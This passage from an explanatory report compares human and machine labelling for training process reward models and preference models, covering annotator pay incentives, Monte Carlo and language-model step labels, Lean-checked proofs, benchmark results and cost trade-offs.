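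A time limit can turn hourly pay into something like pay per task. If an annotator needs 15 minutes to check a step but is paid for only 10, a careful check reduces a $30 hourly rate to $20. Stopping after 10 minutes keeps the full rate, and any error the annotator misses may never be found. Ghost Workers in the AI Machine links workers' lack of control to riskier AI systems, but its survey covered opinions and working conditions and did not measure label errors or compare accuracy under short and long time limits.

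In the model, unclear quality scores, another complaint in the CWA report, weaken incentives even when the rate is high. If annotators believe that only half of any improvement in their work will show up in their score, the $4 rate motivates them only as much as a $2 rate would, and their predicted attention drops from 80% to 40%.

Companies can have good reasons for these practices. A time limit keeps annotators from inflating their hours, and a secret scoring method is harder to game. For a similar reason, firms supplying OpenAI did not tell annotators when they suspected AI use.

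Developers can give annotators some feedback without revealing everything about how their work is checked. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports a test in which people drew boxes around objects in images and became less accurate on images that took more effort. Of the standard quality-control methods tested first, only visible golden questions, which regularly told people how accurate they had been, improved their work. A developer could use some golden questions for feedback and keep others hidden for deciding pay.

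Annotators bear the cost of unpaid training, which makes a job less attractive and the participation constraint harder to satisfy. But the training may also lead them to work more carefully, if being removed would mean another 12 unpaid hours of it on the next platform.

Sudden cancellations weaken the threat of removal. Bianet reports that even specialists on $150 an hour or more are treated as expendable, and good terms can disappear quickly, as when Mercor replaced a $21 project with a $16 one. In the earlier example, a 20% risk of removal from a job worth an extra $50 a week had an expected cost of $200 when the project had 20 weeks left. If the annotator expects the project to end in four weeks, that cost falls to $40, half of what random clicking saves. Removing careful annotators by mistake weakens the threat further, because its deterrent effect depends on how much carelessness raises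 the risk of removal.

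## Replacing human step labels with machine labels

Machine labels avoid the problems of annotator effort and pay, but they have different errors from human labels. Developers produce machine step labels in two main ways. In the first, a model finishes a partial solution many times and a program counts how often the answer is right. In the second, a strong language model reads the solution and looks for the first mistake.

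### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. Their method is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a quantity by random sampling:

1. Start with a problem whose answer is known and a model's solution to it.
2. Cut the solution off after one step and have a second model, the completer, finish it several times.
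3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Give the step a score equal to the share of continuations that were right.
5. Repeat for every other step.

A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation reaches it and "incorrect" if none does. The table shows both labels for the pencil solution from the first section, using invented counts for eight continuations per step.

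| Step | Continuations that reach 6 | Soft label | Hard label | Annotator's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 12 = 48 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | Correct | Correct |
| 2. 48 − 18 = 40 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 3. 40 ÷ 5 = 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | Incorrect | None (after the first mistake) |

After step 2, five continuations correct 48 − 18 to 30 and reach the right answer, so the wrong step scores 0.63 and gets the hard label "correct". After step 3, every continuation repeats the 8. The hard labels therefore place the first mistake at step 3, and a PRM trained on them would learn to accept a faulty subtraction and reject a sound division.

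The opposite mistake is common on hard problems. If the completer solves a problem from a sound step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the sound step will get the label "incorrect". Sampling more continuations reduces this error but makes wrong steps more likely to get the label "correct". If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the step gets the hard label "correct" 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% with eight.

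Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations (plus or minus about 5 points, given the small sample), and less often with more. Soft labels got closer to the human ones with more continuations, but PRMs trained on them were no better than PRMs trained on hard labels. The labels were also clearly worse when the completer's training data left out the problems being labelled, so the method may be less accurate on new problems.

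Eight continuations from each step of an eight-step solution make 64. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this number with a binary search, part of their OmegaPRM method. They test the middle of the solution first. If any continuation from there reaches the right answer, they look for the first mistake in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. In their example, the share of right answers was 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so three tests put the first mistake at step 7. With eight continuations per test, the search takes 24 continuations instead of 64.

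The search is more vulnerable to recoveries than testing every step is. If the mistake is in step 2 but one continuation from step 4 still reaches the right answer, the search moves to the second half of the solution and never tests step 2. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million labels this way without annotators. They also adapted OpenAI's focus on convincing wrong answers by favouring continuations that went wrong from a point where most others succeeded.

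### Asking a language model to find the mistake

The second method doesn't require a known answer. A language model reads the problem and the numbered steps, comments on each step, and then either identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none.

Having a model read each solution is also cheaper than Monte Carlo estimation. Based on Duan and colleagues' token counts and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one reading by QwQ-32B costs 0.2 cents per solution, while a dataset that combined both methods cost 2.4 cents per solution. At $30 an hour, ten human labels that take a minute each would cost $5, not counting any review.

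However, language models are erratic judges. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift a model's score on ProcessBench by 3 to 4 points out of 100. Some models tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached their output limit without giving a verdict.

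Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared both methods with human labels. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and they trained the same model, with 7 billion parameters, on labels from each source. They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, whose score combines two accuracies:

score = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here a is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first mistake, and b is the percentage of sound solutions it accepts. A PRM that accepts everything scores 0.

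| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

The two machine methods labelled the same solutions, so the difference in their results comes from the labels. The human labels covered different solutions, all to problems from the MATH collection, yet the PRM trained on them did best on the harder olympiad problems.

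On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the language model's labels accepted 95.4% of the sound solutions but found the mistake in only 22.3% of the faulty ones. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found 12.1% of the mistakes and rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. One would expect this if the completer often failed to solve hard problems even from a sound step.

Best-of-N ranked the three kinds of labels in the reverse order. With eight solutions per problem, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the language model's labels and 64.9% for human ones. All three did worse than choosing the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the test, because a PRM can score well on best-of-N by accepting bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They also tested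 PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A PRM trained on the published Math-Shepherd labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of them on average, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

Wang, Li and colleagues had earlier reported that their machine labels beat the human-labelled PRM800K on MATH, but they measured this with best-of-N. Their dataset was also four times as large, and its solutions were more like the ones in the test.

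A Monte Carlo score also differs from an annotator's label because it predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. Multiplying the scores of several steps therefore counts the same risk repeatedly. If three steps are all correct and a model can finish the problem from each of them 80% of the time, the product is only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score alone worked better than the product for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo scores.

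### Keeping the labels that agree

Because the two methods make different mistakes, agreement between them is good evidence that a label is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if both methods placed its first error at the same step. They call this consensus filtering.

Suppose one step of an eight-step solution contains a mistake. Monte Carlo estimation picks the right step 60% of the time, the language model picks it 70% of the time, and each otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. If their errors are independent, both pick the right step 42% of the time and the same wrong step less than 2% of the time. The filter would keep the roughly 44% of such solutions on which they agree, and 96% of the kept labels would be right.

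Filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on those did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. On a larger set of 3 million solutions, hard and soft Monte Carlo labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering removed half the solutions.

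The best rule was to label a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Requiring more successes before accepting a step made the PRM worse, which suggests that rejecting correct steps did more harm than accepting a few wrong steps that the completer had recovered from.

Discarding 60% of the solutions makes each kept one 2.5 times as expensive, which hardly matters at a few cents each. The greater risk is that the two tests' errors aren't independent. If the completer corrects a subtle slip without comment and the language model misses it, the slip will pass both tests. The filter also tends to remove subtle errors, as did the discarding of disputed solutions for ProcessBench.

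The 7-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team released after filtering scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It found the wrong step in 53.9% of the solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Why 57.5 and 75.0 don't settle the matter

Duan and colleagues reported an even larger advantage for machine labels in April 2025. Their ActPRM, trained on QwQ-32B's labels for solutions that the PRM was unsure about, scored 75.0 on ProcessBench. The best score they listed for a PRM of similar size trained on PRM800K was 57.5, from a model called PURE-PRM-7B. (They raised the machine-labelled score to 76.0 by training Qwen's released PRM further on their own data.)

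Both models started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics models, but much else differed.

| | PURE-PRM-7B | ActPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from | Annotators | QwQ-32B |
| Labelled solutions | About 75,000 | About 624,000 |
| Problems | At most 12,000, all from MATH | The much broader NuminaMath collection |
| Solutions written by | A version of GPT-4 | Qwen models |
| ProcessBench score | 57.5 | 75.0 |

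ProcessBench consists of solutions by Qwen and Llama models, so ActPRM's training data looked more like the test. ActPRM's unusual design, with many output layers, doesn't explain the gap, because the same design scored only 56.0 when Duan and colleagues trained it on PRM800K.

A PRM's performance depends heavily on the quality of the model that labels its training data. When Zhang and colleagues used labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, the resulting PRM scored 46.5. QwQ-32B scores 81.6, and a PRM trained on 100,000 solutions it labelled scored 67.3. Training on human labels gave a score between the two PRMs' scores. These results come from different experiments, but they make it hard to rank machine labels as a single category against human ones.

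*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) is further evidence that the 57.5 is not a limit on human labels. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, to check the solutions in PRM800K. This training raised the model's ProcessBench score from 74.3, almost as high as ActPRM's, to 83.0, so the human labels added about 9 points. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore came from a better starting model and from letting it reason before giving a verdict.

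The strongest general models score well on ProcessBench without special training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues had listed 87.9 for the much older o1-mini, with different instructions. The test probably no longer separates strong models well, and some of the remaining errors may be disagreements with the annotators about what counts as a mistake.

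Training PRMs without step labels has had mixed results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a PRM trained without any labels beat a language-model judge by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on olympiad problems. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically derived pseudo-labels did very poorly on ProcessBench, and the paper concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for finding mistakes.

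### Where machine verifiers fail

Good scores on ProcessBench didn't carry over to the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, which took over 500 hours to label. The table shows how well four models found the first mistake in a solution on each test, using the same kind of score.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 74.3 | 26.0 |
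| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The first three are PRMs trained on machine labels. The two Qwen PRMs were trained on problems with known answers, because Monte Carlo estimation requires them, whereas 78.5% of the Hard2Verify solutions are to open-ended questions. Those solutions also came from much stronger models. GPT-5 had the highest score of the 29 models Pandit and colleagues tested, 69.7.

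Weak verifiers failed mainly by marking nearly every step correct. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the incorrect ones, as calculated from the published averages. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both of the subtle mistakes described in the section on costs. Training a PRM on labels like these would teach it to accept incomplete proofs.

When Pandit and colleagues let the open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer, its score for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking the majority verdict from up to 16 quick readings by a smaller version of the model made almost no difference.

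When asked to label every step instead of just naming the first wrong one, GPT-5 improved its score for finding the first mistake from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5 to 62.8. Several weaker models got worse.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Hard2Verify to test newer models on an easier task, judging whether a whole solution is correct. The score averages a model's accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 50.

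| Model | Judging whole Hard2Verify solutions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 | 89.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 |

The first two scores are from Pandit and colleagues, who used different instructions. Only 42 of the 200 solutions are sound, so misjudging one of them changes the score by 1.2 points, and GPT-5's small lead over Claude Fable 5.1 means little. Still, the scores show that strong general models judge frontier proofs far better than the PRMs of early 2025. They don't measure how reliably the newer models locate a mistake, which a step label requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

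### Stretching a few human labels

Developers can also use human labels to check a machine's work. Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model write detailed checks of solutions from PRM800K, with a verdict on every step. They kept a check only if all its verdicts matched the human labels and it wasn't too long. They trained other models, which they called ThinkPRM, on 1,000 of these checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of the dataset.

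The 14-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM beat a conventional PRM built from the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels. Its lead was up to 8 points on the olympiad parts of ProcessBench. ThinkPRM also did better at picking answers to physics questions and programming problems, although its training data contained only mathematics.

At a minute per label and $30 an hour, 8,000 labels would cost $4,000 and 712,000 would cost $356,000. Labels for proofs as hard as those in Hard2Verify would cost roughly $25 each, or about $200,000 for 8,000. The number needed may be somewhat higher than 8,000, because that figure counts only the checks Khalifa and colleagues kept, and they also needed human labels to reject the others.

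Known final answers were not a good substitute for human step labels in choosing which checks to train on. Khalifa and colleagues tried keeping every check whose last verdict matched whether the final answer was right, regardless of its verdicts on earlier steps. This gave them 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the PRM trained on them was substantially worse. A check can mark a sound step as wrong and miss the real mistake, yet still be correct that the final answer is wrong.

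ThinkPRM depends heavily on what the underlying model has already learned, so the 1% figure may not hold in a field where reasoning models are weak. It also generates a long check of each solution, which takes far more computation than scoring the solution with a conventional PRM.

### Labels from a proof checker

Proofs have no final answer to compare, but a program can check them if someone writes them in a formal language. Lean, the best-known program of this kind, would reject 48 − 18 = 40 with certainty if given a formal version of the pencil solution.

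Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label proofs in ordinary language. A Claude model wrote each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a formal step, without seeing Lean's output. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. If one failed, a second call to a language model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the formal wording, and tried once to repair the wording. The researchers labelled the sentences before the first failure "correct" and the rest "incorrect". This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

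Lean checks formal steps exactly, but the label on the matching sentence may still be wrong. A sound sentence is labelled "incorrect" if the model pairs it with a badly written formal step. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no mistake in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed every proof whose failure seemed to come from the formal version. Even in the two largest classes of mathematical error that remained, Claude considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Claude can be wrong too, but the "correct" labels look much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones.

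The labels were still useful. The table compares Qwen3-4B before training with two versions that received the same number of training updates. The measures differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Before training | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Hard2Verify, whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

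Human labels worked better on ProcessBench, where most problems have a short answer, and Lean labels worked better on proofs. Again, the datasets differ in more than their labels. PRM800K contains a 2023 model's solutions to school competition problems, while the Lean data contains proofs by much stronger models. Human labels on those same proofs might have worked better still, but nobody has paid for them.

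Lean labels also require a theorem that someone has already stated formally. The collection consists mostly of algebra, inequalities, number theory and existence problems, with little calculus or combinatorics.

### What people still need to label

Developers need human labels to find out how good machine labels are. The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 was visible only because people had labelled Hard2Verify. A test built from machine labels is harder to interpret. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also built a test from 200 proofs labelled with Lean, and all four commercial models disagreed with the Lean labels on the same 26 proofs. Either these proofs are unusually hard or some of the labels are wrong, and a mathematician would have to check which.

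The same need exists outside mathematics. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a dataset with a human label on every step to test reward models for AI agents that operate a computer.

A modest number of human labels can also correct a machine's totals. Suppose annotators find that a verifier flags 60% of faulty solutions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it flags 20% of a new batch, the true share of faulty solutions is

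(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 27%

This works only if the two rates hold for the new batch, so the developer needs fresh human labels whenever the problems get harder or a stronger model writes the solutions. The developer can also use human labels to check whether a PRM's scores are calibrated, for example whether about 90% of the steps it scores at 0.9 are correct. Khalifa and colleagues warn that the scores of PRMs like theirs tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

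Human labels are needed most in fields where nothing else can settle whether a step is right. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are accurate, cheap to run and hard to fool exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. A legal argument has no known answer for Monte Carlo estimation to compare results against, and no formal version for Lean to check. A language model can judge the argument, but someone with legal training has to establish how often the model is wrong.

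Expert judgements also remain useful for training verifiers of advanced proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier rewarded for agreeing with experts' assessments, which scored 82.1 and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. It checks each proof eight times and accepts only proofs that pass every check. If one check caught a subtle error 40% of the time, eight independent checks would catch it 98% of the time, whereas a majority vote would usually miss it. But if each check wrongly rejected 3% of sound proofs, eight would reject 22% of them. The developer needs expert-judged proofs to measure both effects and decide whether requiring all eight passes is worthwhile.

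## What a fixed budget buys: human or machine preference data

Preference comparisons can also come from people or machines, and the price difference is large enough to change which is the better buy. Researchers often train one model on human labels and another on the same number of machine labels, then see which does better. Suppose each model gets 10,000 comparisons and the one trained on human labels does slightly better. At $1.30 per human comparison and one cent per machine comparison, the human labels cost $13,000 and the machine labels $100. A developer with $13,000 could instead buy 1.3 million machine comparisons, and this test doesn't show how well a model trained on those would do.

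*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives human and machine annotation the same budget. It prices a human comparison at $1.30 and a machine one at 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization, so the human one costs 127 times as much for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarization.

### What a preference comparison costs

Other projects report quite different prices. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that comparing two summaries costs 67 cents for a person, based on Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words, and 6 cents for a language model. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators judged each pair for a total of ¥6.30, while a model ranked nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, which is under ¥0.01 for each of the 36 possible pairs. By February 2025, *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter) reported paying about a tenth of a cent per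 comparison by GPT-4o.

| Source | Human comparison | Machine comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.30 (three annotators) | ¥0.009 | 700 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarization | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

The ratio depends heavily on how people and models do the labeling. Banerjee and colleagues had a model judge every pair 32 times and took the majority verdict, and this judging accounted for 99% of the cost of their machine data. On helpfulness, a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time. Using one vote per pair would have cut the price to about a twentieth of a cent and raised the ratio to roughly 2,800.

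The $1.30 is an inference from an older project. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues reported paying crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 conversations in which the workers tried to provoke harmful replies. The published dataset has about 45,000 conversations, so the price works out at $1.30 to $1.55 each, depending on which count is used. At $30 an hour, $1.30 pays for 2.6 minutes, which is plausible for comparing two short answers but far too little for comparing two legal briefs.

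### What the money bought

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on helpful conversation and on summarizing Reddit posts. For the machine data, a small language model wrote both sides of a conversation, or a post and its summary, in the voice of a randomly chosen persona. It wrote two versions of the final answer, and a larger model picked the better one. The human data came from existing public datasets.

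Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers. The trained model then answered 2,048 new prompts, and another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. The win rate is how often the judging model chose the trained model's answer.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Machine, helpfulness | Machine, summarization |
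|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The models trained on machine data made most of their helpfulness gains within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000 and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest watching for unfinished answers as an easy way to spot when more data has stopped helping. They think the quality of the data limited the gains, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it.

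At these budgets, training on up to 769 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset made by annotators with explicit guidelines, barely changed the models' performance. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen trained on human data beat the best results from machine data, but Olmo still fell short. Banerjee and colleagues tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up at well under $13,000.

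On summarization, human data never produced results as good as machine data did. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with machine data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and a little human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human comparisons, recovered to 42% with 6,000, and reached 53% with 12,000, which would cost $15,600. A few hundred dollars of machine data raised its win rate above 53%.

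Human labels would have lost on summarization whatever they cost, because machine data won even with about the same number of comparisons. At 1.94 cents each, 10,000 machine comparisons cost $194, and most of the gain from machine data came within the first $100.

Human comparisons also varied in quality. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset ended up worse than before training in all three model families. The preferences in that dataset came from Reddit scores, not direct comparisons. A comment counted as better if it had outscored an earlier one on the same post. Jokes and visibility also raise a comment's score, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a large difference in score didn't solve the problem.

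Anthropic's helpfulness data gave results between those of the other two datasets, although the test prompts came from the same source. (The paper is inconsistent here, because an appendix lists this dataset as used only for testing.)

### Splitting $13,000 between people and machines

A developer might hope to get the best of both by buying some of each. If a share α of a budget B goes to people, the numbers of comparisons are

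human comparisons = α × B / 1.30

machine comparisons = (1 − α) × B / 0.0102

Spending 95% of a $13,000 budget on people ($12,350) buys 9,500 human comparisons. The remaining $650 buys about 63,700 machine comparisons, so people supply only 13% of the training data.

| Share spent on people | Human comparisons | Machine comparisons | Machine per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 637,000 | 127 |
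| 90% | 9,000 | 127,500 | 14 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 63,700 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 12,700 | 1.3 |

Banerjee and colleagues tested splits from 95% to 99%. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summarization was between 52% and 56% with every mixture, below the 59% it reached with human data alone. Similarly, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model trained on both kinds of feedback beat one trained on human feedback alone 48% of the time.

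Some mixtures did worse than either source alone. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution should give a result between the two. The models may also have learned conflicting habits from the two sources. On summarization, models trained on human data wrote 213 tokens on average, those trained on machine data wrote 92, and those trained on the mixture wrote 37.

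### How far the result can be trusted

A language model chose the winners, so the results could favour data that another language model had labelled. Banerjee and colleagues checked its choices by having two of the authors label the same 50 comparisons for each task. They also ran a second, newer model as a judge on a much larger sample.

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
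| The two annotators | 80% (κ = 0.58) | 60% (κ = 0.21) |
| First annotator and the judge | 72% (κ = 0.43) | 78% (κ = 0.56) |
| Second annotator and the judge | 76% (κ = 0.50) | 66% (κ = 0.30) |
| The judge and the second model | 84% (κ = 0.44) | 66% (κ = 0.30) |

The judge agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. That is reassuring on helpfulness, but on summarization the two annotators agreed only a little more often than chance. With 50 comparisons, the 60% could also be off by about 14 points in either direction. And the annotators followed the same instructions as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that ordinary readers would choose the same summaries.

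Those instructions may have given the machine data an advantage on summarization. The model that labelled the training pairs and the model that judged the test used similar criteria, and both were instructed to give little weight to polished prose. The common bias of language-model judges toward long answers can't explain the result, because models trained on machine data gave shorter answers than those trained on human data.

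Hakimi and colleagues avoided the problem of machine judges by testing their hate-speech classifiers against human labels. They paid 8.3 cents for a human label and about a tenth of a cent for one from GPT-5.2. Classifiers trained on 24,774 machine labels, which cost $28, did considerably better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. This worked only when the model answered the same two questions as the annotators, which were whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. Labelling a comment is simpler than choosing between two essays, but the result shows that many cheap machine labels can train a better classifier than fewer human labels, even when it is tested against human labels.

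Banerjee and colleagues also repeated their calculations with human prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and the conclusions held, but that range is narrow. The 10,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons would have cost $6,700 at 67 cents each and $1,000 at 10 cents. A developer who could buy them that cheaply would have had human data that beat machine data for two of the three models, at a budget where machine data had already stopped helping. At $15 each, the cost of ten minutes of a $90-an-hour specialist's time, the comparisons would have cost $150,000.

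The budgets covered only the data. Training on 98,000 comparisons takes far more computing than training on 769, which somewhat reduces the machine data's advantage.

The larger problem is that the datasets contained different answers as well as different judgements. The human comparisons for summarization date from 2020, so Reddit users or models of that time wrote the summaries in them. A much more recent model wrote the summaries in the machine data. Because training began by imitating the preferred answers, some of the machine data's advantage probably came from better answers rather than better judgements. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers would have needed to pay people to judge the machine-written pairs.

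All the human comparisons also came from a dataset, and nobody selected the pairs that a machine was likely to label incorrectly.

### Using people to guide the machines

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a project in which people did much of their work on such pairs. The researchers started with 40 million existing comparisons, most of them labelled by machines, and improved them in eight rounds:

1. Annotators checked a set of comparisons carefully, with access to search engines and language models.
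2. The researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
3. For each human-checked pair, they looked for similar unchecked pairs. They took up to eight if the reward model had got the pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently it had got it right.
4. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions.

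The researchers then trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to help filter the rest of the collection. This produced 26 million comparisons without further human work.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a human-checked pair at 10 to 70 cents. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and the team completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. That implies 80,000 to 120,000 pairs (elsewhere the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000) and a total cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Some researchers annotated without pay, so a company would have to budget more.

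The researchers also ran the eight rounds without human guidance. The table shows the average scores of the resulting reward models on a set of standard tests. For the last column, the researchers also trained on the pairs they had rejected, with the preferences reversed.

| Who checked the comparisons | Rejected pairs left out | Rejected pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72.2 | |
| Language models and a reward model | 74.2 | 74.5 |
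| The same, guided by people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The machine-only version levelled off at about 74, much as the machine data had in the fixed-budget study. Human guidance added 5 to 9 points. The researchers didn't match the two versions' costs, but spending more on the same machine-only process would probably not have closed the gap, because it had already stopped improving.

The annotators' tools mattered too. In a smaller test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and language models as well. A comparison from an unaided annotator may therefore be poor value even at 10 cents.

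*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a formula for planning such a project:

budget = (human price × human-checked pairs) + (guided machine price × machine-labelled pairs) + (filtering price × filtered pairs)

Its example assumes a budget of $50,000 and prices of 50 cents for a human-checked pair, 5 cents for a machine-labelled pair and 1 cent for a filtered pair. It allots $25,000 to 50,000 human-checked pairs and $25,000 to 500,000 machine-labelled ones, which leaves nothing for the several million filtered pairs it also includes. The budget could instead cover 50,000 human-checked pairs for $25,000, 300,000 machine-labelled pairs for $15,000 and a million filtered pairs for $10,000, with half the money spent on less than 4% of the data.

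### Predicting which comparisons need a person

A developer can also send each comparison to either a person or a machine. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model disagreed with its training label. They automatically reversed the labels with the strongest disagreement and sent the next most doubtful pairs to people. They retrained the reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the machine labels that looked most reliable.

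On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised it about a sixteenth as much. The table shows how often chatbots trained with DPO on each set of labels beat an earlier version of the same model.

| Labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summarization |
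|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on 6–7% of pairs at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people on 6–7% of pairs chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The accuracy figures look too high for ordinary human labels. The people who made the Anthropic data agreed with one another on only about 63% of pairs, and no reward model could match such inconsistent labels 90% of the time. The labels that Xu and colleagues treated as correct were probably much more consistent, which would make human corrections look more useful than they are in practice.

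Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, predict where a machine label is likely to be wrong by asking stronger models. A small model estimates the probability p that a given person prefers answer A. Three stronger models make the same estimate, and their average is μ. The expected error of the small model's label is

μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²

If p is 0.9 and μ is also 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.3, the expected error is 0.57, so an annotator's time is better spent on the second comparison.

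The method also prioritizes people whose preferences the small model predicts badly. In the main tests, the same improvement counts 2.5 times as much for someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9. Without such a rule, the average could improve while the labels for an unusual minority stayed poor.

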